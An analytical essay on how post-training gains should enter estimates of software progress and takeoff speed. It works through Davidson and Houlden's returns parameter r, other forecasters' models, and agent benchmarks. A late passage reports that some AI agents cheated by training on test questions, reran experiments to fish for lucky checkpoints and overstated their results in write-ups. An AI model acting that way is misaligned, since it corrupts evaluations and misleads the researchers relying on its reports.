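Training efficiency and running efficiency can also improve at different rates. If a new method gives the same performance with half the parameters, the model takes half as much compute to run but only a quarter as much to train, since the developer also trains it on half the data. With such improvements, training efficiency doubles twice for every doubling in running efficiency. Distillation and quantisation (storing a model's weights with fewer digits) mainly improve running efficiency, which has the opposite effect. Eth and Davidson assume that the two effects roughly cancel and use a doubling time of 6 months for both.

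### Six months becomes three in different units

Davidson and Houlden also use 6 months, but they explain it as a correction for post-training alone. Epoch AI's figure of 8 or 9 months excludes post-training enhancements, so they reason that the true figure must be lower. They then halve it to 3 months, the doubling time in their simulations, to change units rather than to account for more progress.

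Like Eth and Davidson, they measure software in equivalents of parallel copies. A doubling of training efficiency is worth more than a doubling of copies, because the developer can use it to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that put its value at about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. They use 2, so

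software doubling time = 6 months / 2 = 3 months

With 1.7 the result would be 3.5 months, and with 2.5 it would be 2.4.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency of base models | 8 to 9 months | 2.5× to 2.8× |
| Training efficiency with post-training | 6 months | 4× |
| Software, in equivalents of parallel copies | 3 months | 16× |

We can check the 6-month doubling time against their other assumptions. They take effective compute to have grown about 10× a year, with half of the progress coming from software. Half of 10× on a logarithmic scale is √10, or 3.2× a year, which is a doubling time of 7.2 months. This is close enough to 6 months for a rough model, though it is nearer to the usual pretraining rate than to the rate with post-training. A 6-month doubling time means software improves 4× a year. If total growth were still 10×, software would then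 account for 60% of progress, and compute would have grown only 2.5× a year.

The 3-month figure fails the same check if it is read as training efficiency, because software alone would then contribute 16× a year, more than the whole 10×. Using the figure this way in a model of effective compute would overstate software's contribution by a factor of 4 after one year and 64 after three.

The assumption that software provides half of the progress also depends on post-training. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects several estimates of software's share. A study of how well models predict text gives 5% to 40%, Epoch AI's website gives 35%, and Anson Ho's informal estimate is about 50%, apparently higher because it includes post-training enhancements. Davidson and Houlden use a 50% share to convert their results, so they count ten years of software progress as five years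 of AI progress. With a 35% share, they would count it as three and a half years.

If each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies, a CEG of 10 is worth 10², or 100, times as many copies. For a reasoning model, this figure leaves out the extra compute needed to generate longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking uses 20 to 60 times as many tokens, which reduces the gain to about 1.7 to 5 times as many copies. A modeller who enters a CEG without adjusting for the extra inference compute could overstate the improvement in research capacity by more than an order of magnitude, at least until inference takes less compute.

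### The growth equation

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Three equations describe the loop:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software and Ṡ is how fast it rises. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour, L, with compute for experiments, C. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. In the last equation, labour is proportional to software because AI does the research. The remaining letters are constants.

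With C fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Better software supplies more labour, which raises the growth rate through λα, and it makes further improvements harder, which lowers the rate through β. Progress speeds up if λα is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λα / β

is above 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is λα. This is the same ratio as in Eth and Davidson's simpler version, which corresponds to p = 1. The median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so p is 0.3 and r is 1.2.

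A smaller p weakens the effect of r on how doubling times change. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in the simpler version but only 9% longer here. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the last.

Davidson and Houlden also lower r steadily as software approaches its physical limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way there. Their median distance to the limits is 11 orders of magnitude of training efficiency, so progress speeds up for a little under two orders of magnitude and then slows.

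S covers both better pretraining recipes and better scaffolds, and the paper's definition of software includes fine-tuning, scaffolding and techniques like o1. So post-training has no separate term in these equations. It affects the results through the starting speed and the estimate of r.

### The chain of estimates for *r*

The best data on r come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure five times to estimate r for fully automated AI research. The last column below, which does not appear in their paper, recalculates the result using their published steps without the one for post-training.

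| Step | Adjustment | Published *r* | *r* without the post-training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better training also improves capabilities | × 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Post-training enhancements | × 1.45 | 4 | (skipped) |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 3/4 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Researchers cannot move to larger scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
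| Returns get worse before full automation | × 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimated doubling times for image recognition. Epoch AI found 9 months, while OpenAI found 16 months with a method that held capability fixed and so excluded algorithms that help only at new scales. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden suppose that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls by a tenth of its value with each order of magnitude gained. They expect software to gain three of the ten by 2030.

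One judgement about post-training therefore moves the median from one side of the threshold to the other. The 1.45 rests on a brief argument that enhancements improve capabilities and may let models think faster, which "could be a big factor", but that returns may diminish strongly while the base model stays the same. The number agrees with their growth rate, since shortening a doubling time of 8 or 9 months to 6 gives 1.33 to 1.5 times as many doublings a year. But the 6 months is also a judgement, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

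The factor could be smaller than 1.45 and still keep the median above 1. Without it, the chain ends at 0.83, so any value above 1.21 is enough.

#### What crossing the threshold changes

Davidson and Houlden allow r to be up to three times higher or lower than their median estimate, with every ratio in that range equally likely, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. Lowering the whole range by a factor of 1.45 reduces that chance to 41%. Progress then probably doesn't accelerate, whereas before it probably did, though both forecasts are uncertain.

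The first-year difference is also one of degree. In the paper's median case, full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. The table's figures were calculated using the paper's formula, with the distance to the limits set at 88 doublings (11 years of AI progress at eight doublings each) and the other parameters at their medians. These figures are not in the paper either.

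| Case | Software doublings in the first year | Years of AI progress at recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| r starts at 1.2 | about 35 | 4.4 |
| r starts at 0.83 | about 18 | 2.3 |

Even the slower case is more than four times as fast as the recent pace of four software doublings a year. A modeller who leaves post-training out of r should also leave it out of the starting speed. If leaving it out lengthens the recent doubling time from 3 months to about 4.4 months, there are about 15 doublings in the first year.

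#### Adjustments that depend on each other

Dropping the 1.45 and keeping everything else may leave the lower estimate of r too high. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for compute not growing, partly because experiments on post-training need less compute. Eth and Davidson similarly suggest that researchers short of chips could turn to fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting. Without post-training, the cut for compute should be larger, and r would end below 0.8. This argument was stronger in early 2025 than it is now, because reasoning training has since grown to the scale of pretraining at some companies, but it still holds for prompts and scaffolds.

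The last step of the published chain has a problem in the other direction, because it assumes that software moves one order of magnitude closer to its limits every two years, which is the rate for pretraining alone. If post-training raises the rate to 4× a year, software covers 3.6 orders of magnitude in the same six years instead of 3, and r ends at about 1.1 instead of 1.2. Faster progress uses up the remaining room for improvement sooner, so a modeller who counts post-training in the returns should also count it in this step.

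Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for running costs alone, which avoids converting capabilities into copies. They start again from 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency may produce only half as many doublings in running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for a different set of post-training techniques: distillation, pruning (removing parameters), quantisation, reusing earlier results, and sending easy tasks to smaller models. They conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without better capabilities.

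That version leaves out the three reductions at the end of the main chain, which together multiply r by about 0.3. If they apply to running costs too, the range of 1 to 2 becomes 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration in this model therefore depends heavily on capability gains, and post-training is one of their main sources.

### Why tripling the rate only doubles *r*

The value of r is a ratio of doublings, so it depends on the logarithm of the growth rate:

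r = log(yearly factor for software) / log(yearly factor for cumulative research effort)

If effort doubles every year, software growth of 3× gives an r of 1.6 and growth of 10× gives 3.3. Replacing 3× with 10× multiplies r by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, whatever the growth in effort. In general, adding post-training growth of *q* to pretraining growth of *g* multiplies r by 1 + log *q* / log *g*.

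The next table applies this rule to pretraining growth of 3× a year and carries each result through the remaining steps of Davidson and Houlden's calculation.

| Post-training growth per year | Total software growth per year | Factor applied to *r* | *r* at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.26× | 3.8× | 1.21 | 1.0 |
| 1.64× | 4.9× | 1.45 | 1.2 |
| 2.15× | 6.5× | 1.70 | 1.4 |
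| 3.3× | 10× | 2.10 | 1.7 |

Post-training growth of only 26% a year is enough to bring the median up to the threshold. Eth and Davidson make the same kind of calculation with Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training. This is close to the 2.8× Anthropic cited for pretraining algorithms, so including post-training should double r. They allow a factor of up to 2 for post-training and faster thinking together, and plausibly another factor of 2 for capabilities. Applying both factors in full to the computer vision estimate of 1.4 would give 5.6, but their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

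Because r depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, errors in that rate affect r less than they affect the estimated level of software efficiency. A forecaster who assumes efficiency grows 10× a year when it actually grows 3× will overestimate efficiency by a factor of 37 after three years, but will overestimate r by a factor of only about 2. But when r is near 1, an error of that size is enough to reverse the conclusion.

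The rule assumes that research effort stays the same when the modeller adds post-training to the output. In the vision study, Epoch AI measured effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The count didn't require any work on reasoning training or scaffolds for language models. If post-training staff grew faster than other research staff, including them raises the growth rate of total effort. If effort grew 2.5× a year instead of 2×, software growth of 10× a year would give an r of 2.5 instead of 3.3.

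### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses a growth law similar to Davidson and Houlden's but defines the research input differently, as the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. After full automation, better taste alone can make progress accelerate if taste improves enough with each doubling of effective compute to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

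Post-training gains enter the AI Futures Project's model through its measure of capability. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model now links effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points, and the project set the line to match a score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. The index scores released models after their reasoning training, so the scores include the gains from that training. The project's other two anchors for the date of full coding automation, company revenue and the speed-up that engineers get from AI, also reflect finished products rather than base models.

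Because the observed 15 points a year are fixed, a modeller who decides to count more post-training as software does not make current progress any faster. The decision changes how much of it comes from software. Suppose that training compute grows 4× a year:

| Assumed software growth | Points per tenfold increase in effective compute | Points a year from software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
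| 3× a year | 13.9 | 6.6 | 44% |
| 10× a year | 9.4 | 9.4 | 62% |

The two rows fit the same index scores but imply different rates of progress if the supply of chips stops growing. Before any speed-up from AI research, progress would fall to 6.6 points a year in the first row and 9.4 in the second. Each tenfold increase in effective compute also adds fewer points in the second row, so a modeller who raised the software rate but kept the old value of 13.9 points would overestimate progress.

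Combining all software gains into one factor hides differences in how quickly developers can use them. The August update added a simulation of the leading company's training run, because a company has to train a model before it benefits from new software, and this made takeoff somewhat slower. The delay makes sense for a new pretraining recipe, but a better scaffold works with an existing model. A separate factor for post-training would let the modeller exempt such gains from the delay. The exemption might not change much, since Davidson and Houlden found almost the same results when they added retraining time to a version of their own model.

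In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded most of the simulated futures, keeping only those that had reached an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 by November 2026. They derived this figure from METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that about 80% of the change was due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given such a speed-up by that date less than a 4% chance.

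In the remaining runs, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers is February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moves later. They all now expect such an AI to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

The November method adds no separate term for post-training, but its forecast depends on what caused a recent gain. If AI caused only half of the doubling, and the rest came from a larger base model or a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, the AI-driven speed-up would be 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Filtering for 1.7 would then select runs in which AI speeds up its own development too much, and the error would grow during the simulated takeoff.

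## Whether post-training gains belong in the software-progress rate

One judgement about post-training raises Davidson and Houlden's median for *r* from 0.8 to 1.2, past the threshold above which progress speeds up. Better measurement alone won't resolve disagreement over that judgement, because people also disagree about what a takeoff model should count.

### The case for counting them in full

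In a takeoff model, the AI systems that do the research have been through post-training and work inside a scaffold, because a base model can't run an experiment or read the results. If reasoning training makes these systems better researchers, research speeds up just as it would with a better pretraining recipe. A modeller who left out post-training would have to report almost no software progress in a year when systems built on the same base model went from answering questions to running experiments.

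Developers also get much of their progress from post-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Dario Amodei saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. The article compares the base model to a racing car's chassis and engine, built before the season, and post-training to the changes the team makes throughout the year. OLMoE's developers raised the open model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

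Many enhancements also take little compute to test, which matters if the stock of chips is fixed. METR (2026) notes that a developer may not know how well a new pretraining algorithm works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on training. It expects some improvements in post-training, elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do) and the efficiency of running models to be cheap to verify. Davidson and Houlden rely on a similar point in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*.

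In one extreme case, a model's score nearly tripled without any further training. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI agents learn to play games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks with the official scaffold. OpenAI then turned on one setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and another that condenses a long history. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. However, OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a forecaster whose data come from those products has already counted this gain.

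### Whether gains run out on a fixed base model

Davidson and Houlden allow that returns to post-training may diminish strongly while the base model stays the same. Interconnects gives a reason to expect this with its "elicitation" view, in which post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, every enhancement would use up some of the base model's limited stock of hidden ability.

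Suppose the stock of untapped post-training gains is worth a factor of 100, and each year's work captures half of what remains on a logarithmic scale. Post-training then adds a factor of 10 in the first year, 3.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. A forecast that extended the first year's rate would be far too high by the third year.

The best evidence for this view is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can raise scores more than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions. That would be surprising if the model were learning the mathematics from scratch. Cheng and colleagues also found that an untrained model can already reach many of the same solutions within 1,024 attempts, which fits this view.

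One project, however, kept improving a model's mathematics with up to 14.3 million examples, which looks more like teaching new skills. Interconnects replies that most of that improvement came early in training. It accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

Even if the elicitation view is right, it doesn't justify leaving post-training out of the software-progress rate. A takeoff model holds the number of chips fixed but lets the base model change. A company can use the same chips to train a new base model with a better recipe, and that model may have more hidden ability to draw out. The elicitation view is therefore a reason to tie the post-training rate to the rate at which base models improve.

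It is uncertain how closely to tie post-training gains to improvements in base models. Interconnects reports that bigger base models can absorb more varied changes, but a company with a fixed supply of chips can't make its base models much bigger for long. Nobody has measured whether a better model of the same size makes new post-training gains possible as well as a larger one does.

### Narrow gains and expensive ones

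A takeoff model requires an estimate of how much post-training enhancements help with AI research, but developers usually report gains on benchmarks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI worries that companies train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use, which would make software progress look faster than it is. He lowers his estimate only slightly for this, because models generalise to some extent.

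This objection is weaker for AI research than for most kinds of work. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which are the tasks that suit reasoning training best. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on such abilities and concluded that the abilities are also getting harder to measure. Gains on well-specified tasks may not extend to choosing which experiments to run. A modeller can account for this by measuring the gain on research tasks instead of discounting every enhancement equally.

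Inference compute also needs a separate correction for each enhancement, because a single discount for post-training would be wrong for both extended thinking and OpenAI's two settings. Extended thinking can use dozens of times as many tokens, which leaves fewer copies running on the same chips. OpenAI's two settings shortened the output, which would let the same chips run more copies if it lowered total compute.

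### Training compute as a bottleneck

The claim that post-training takes little compute has become less true since 2023. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. He compares this to the state of pretraining at the start of 2023.

OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark for AI research agents, budgets 20,864 H100-hours for each run of its sample post-training task, slightly more than the 18,432 for its sample pretraining task. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, the post-training run costs between $52,000 and $63,000. Trying a new prompt or scaffold can still be very cheap, but testing a new reinforcement-learning method at a useful scale often isn't.

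Ho argues that developers achieved much of the gain Gundlach and colleagues measured by training larger models rather than by having new ideas, because two scale-dependent improvements account for most of it. In models of a software explosion, however, such gains come from research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. Ho knows of none that includes growth in training compute as a separate source of software progress, so these models may overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

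A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an improvement's gain grows as training compute to the power γ. If compute grows by a factor *k* each year, the gain grows by k^γ a year even if nobody invents anything. In one comparison that Ho cites, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so γ is about 0.42. With compute growing 4× a year,

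4^0.42 ≈ 1.8

Software would appear to improve 1.8× a year through scaling alone. If the measured rate is 3×, research accounts for only the remaining 1.7×. If research effort doubles each year, *r* then falls from 1.6 to about 0.75. The exponent comes from very small models and an old baseline, so the 0.75 figure is too unreliable to use in a forecast, but it shows that a correction of this kind can push *r* below 1.

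The same may be true of post-training. Ho thinks training from human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although both became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers could have had the ideas earlier, but they needed larger models to find out whether they worked. If computing power stopped growing tomorrow, developers would keep the gains they have at today's scale but miss the further growth that larger training runs would have brought.

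Automated researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding improvements that work very well at the present scale, or by finding many small ones. Ho doubts that this is easy, since human researchers would probably have found such improvements already. He finds better data a more plausible route, and says developers could perhaps get a software explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result. He also thinks better data explains why capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But he adds that the benefit of better data could also depend on scale.

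Ho considers a software explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the question, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks rule it out. He puts the chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

I think Ho's argument justifies a large discount for gains that arrived while reinforcement-learning compute was growing tenfold in a few months. It applies much less to scaffolds, prompts and low-compute fine-tuning, which developers can improve without larger training runs.

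### What Ho and Whitfill want to measure

Ho and Whitfill argue that nobody has good data on either part of the ratio that defines *r*. Researchers have often used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, but a count of language-model papers misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, the Transformer took residual connections, which pass information around a layer, from computer vision. Measuring only the effort inside AI companies leaves out the academic research they use.

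On the output side, researchers have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant. Reasoning models may have made that assumption false.

The equations also fit AI research poorly. Economists developed this kind of growth model for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but inputs to AI research could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The version Ho and Whitfill examine also has no firm limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, and it treats smarter AI as equivalent to a larger quantity of AI.

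Their own estimate uses data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If software grows at a steady rate and the supply of compute then stops growing,

r = (1 − ε) × g_S / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

The growth rates in this formula are natural logarithms of the yearly factors. Software (g_S) grows at 1.1, or 3× a year, compute (g_K) at 1.3, and staff (g_L) at 0.85. The weight of compute in research (ε) is about two-thirds. The denominator is 1.15, so *r* is about 0.3.

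Ho and Whitfill used the 3× pretraining rate. The table repeats their calculation with Ho's later guess of 10× a year, which includes post-training, and with the equal weights for compute and labour that Davidson and Houlden use.

| Software growth per year | *r* if compute's weight is two-thirds | *r* if compute's weight is one-half |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10× | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Including post-training roughly doubles *r*, but the weight given to compute affects it almost as much. If that weight is two-thirds, software would have to improve more than 30× a year for *r* to reach 1.

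These values count doublings of training efficiency. If each doubling is worth two doublings of parallel copies, as Davidson and Houlden assume, all four values double. The 10× row is then above 1 in both columns, while the 3× row is at or below 1. These figures don't yet include any discount for gains that require larger training runs.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now teach us more than further analysis of existing data. They propose measuring how much of software progress comes from data, randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to see how much less they achieve with less compute, and checking how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to larger ones. They acknowledge that the last experiment may require a full frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

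In 2025 Ho and Whitfill wrote that if better data explained most software progress, a software explosion could become less likely, but in 2026 Ho suggested that better data might be the way around the compute bottleneck. Both claims could be right, depending on who makes the data. If human experts have to write it, their labour becomes a bottleneck once AI does everything else. If AI can write good practice tasks and check the answers, the data improves along with the AI.

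### Matching outputs with inputs

A modeller who counts post-training as part of research output also has to count the labour, purchased data and compute behind it as inputs. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, one supplier of training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Suppose a company has so far put 80 units of research effort into pretraining and 20 into post-training. A year later the totals are 160 and 100, so overall effort has grown 2.6×. Over that year, pretraining efficiency improved 3×, and all software together improved 10×.

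| What the modeller counts | Output growth | Input growth | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on both sides | 3× | 2× | 1.6 |
| All software, but only pretraining effort | 10× | 2× | 3.3 |
| All software and all effort | 10× | 2.6× | 2.4 |

The second row gives credit for post-training without paying for it. Counting post-training properly still raises *r*, but by only about half as much.

Leaving out an input biases *r* upward when that input has grown faster than the inputs counted. Post-training inputs likely have, since post-training started from a small base and some of its inputs have grown very quickly. But Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so leaving out academia probably biases *r* downward.

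The inputs and outputs must also cover the same years. Ho isn't sure how fast software improved before the recent rise of post-training, so his estimate of 10× a year may not apply to the 2010s and shouldn't be divided by growth in research effort from that decade. A takeoff model should also treat post-training compute separately from research effort, because the compute stops growing when the supply of chips does and AI researchers can't replace it.

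### Can AI agents do post-training research?

Several groups tested in 2026 whether AI agents can improve other models by themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one H100 chip to train a small base model for one of seven benchmarks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about five months earlier, had scored 9.9%.

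The agents did best on function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formatted request to a tool. One agent trained a version of Gemma 3 that scored 89%, while Google's official version scored 67%. But Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent had to improve only one skill.

Most of the advantage of the best agent, Opus 4.6, came from the function-calling test. Rank and colleagues also gave the untrained base models a few solved examples in the prompt, which raised their average to 18.1%. On the other six benchmarks, these prompted models averaged about 22%, while the models that Opus 4.6 post-trained for ten hours averaged about 20%.

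Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. If these scores were used uncorrected in a takeoff model, the gains from cheating would be counted as software progress.

With more time and compute, an agent can come close to the best human results on a fixed target. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues let a system post-train a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human help. Its entry in a public reasoning contest scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain that besides coding well, the agent has to plan each round, build suitable data, keep training runs stable, evaluate the results and keep track of its experiments for many hours.

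#### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study from October 2026, directly tested whether AI agents could invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

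GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure was 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. More than half of the apparent gain disappeared when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol had access to.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups overstated how good and original the results were, so a human researcher would have had to check everything.

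Two newer models probably learned about the human method in training but still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

Research on open questions produced a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents completed the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. R&D World reports that the researchers then gave Fable 5 the logs from a pilot run and asked it to fix the scaffold. A successful fix would, in effect, have been a post-training enhancement for this kind of work, but the model made the mistakes it was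 supposed to correct, such as relying heavily on a single sample.

Tests of pretraining research support this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of about $3,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its setup was inefficient. In a separate contest to improve optimizers, which adjust a model's weights during training, Prime Intellect found that no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

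These results bear more on when AI will automate post-training research than on whether to count the gains. A takeoff model usually starts when AI can do all the research, which today's agents can't. The results also leave out people working with AI, which is how the companies now do most of their research. They suggest that agents will get good at applying known recipes before they can invent new ones. An agent that applies a known recipe to each new base model delivers a known gain sooner, but it doesn't produce the new gains that a yearly rate requires.

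### Which gains to count

A modeller can put each enhancement through the following steps, stopping at the first that removes it.

1. **Measure the gain on AI research.** If it appears only on one benchmark, leave it out. If the forecast already uses a rate based on released models, count only what those models lacked.
2. **Separate software from compute.** Compare the old and new methods with equal training compute, including reinforcement learning. Whatever disappears belongs with compute, and its growth ends when chips stop growing.
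3. **Adjust for inference cost.** Discount a gain that comes from longer thinking by the number of copies it displaces, and raise one that saves compute. Revise the adjustment as models become cheaper to run.
4. **Check whether similar gains keep coming.** Count them in full if they have continued across several base models at roughly constant compute. Better training methods and AI-made practice tasks are the likeliest to qualify. If they shrink on a fixed base model, as prompts and scaffolds often do once training absorbs them, let them grow only as fast as base models improve.
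5. **Enter a change that happened once as a jump.** The arrival of the first reasoning models is the clearest case. The faster progress since then should go through the earlier steps separately.
6. **Add the matching inputs before estimating *r*.** Include the people, data and compute behind every gain that remains. If human experts supply the data and AI can't yet replace them, hold that input fixed in the simulation.

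In a takeoff model, a one-time jump in software should count towards *r*, the returns to research effort, but not towards the starting speed. It should not raise the starting speed because another jump may not follow next year. But research produced the jump, so leaving it out of *r* would understate how productive that research was. The modeller should spread the jump over all the years of effort in the input data. A tenfold jump spread over ten years adds a factor of only 1.26 a year. That would still raise Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of *r* from 0.8 to 1.0 if the inputs stay the same, though counting the research effort behind the jump would lower it somewhat.
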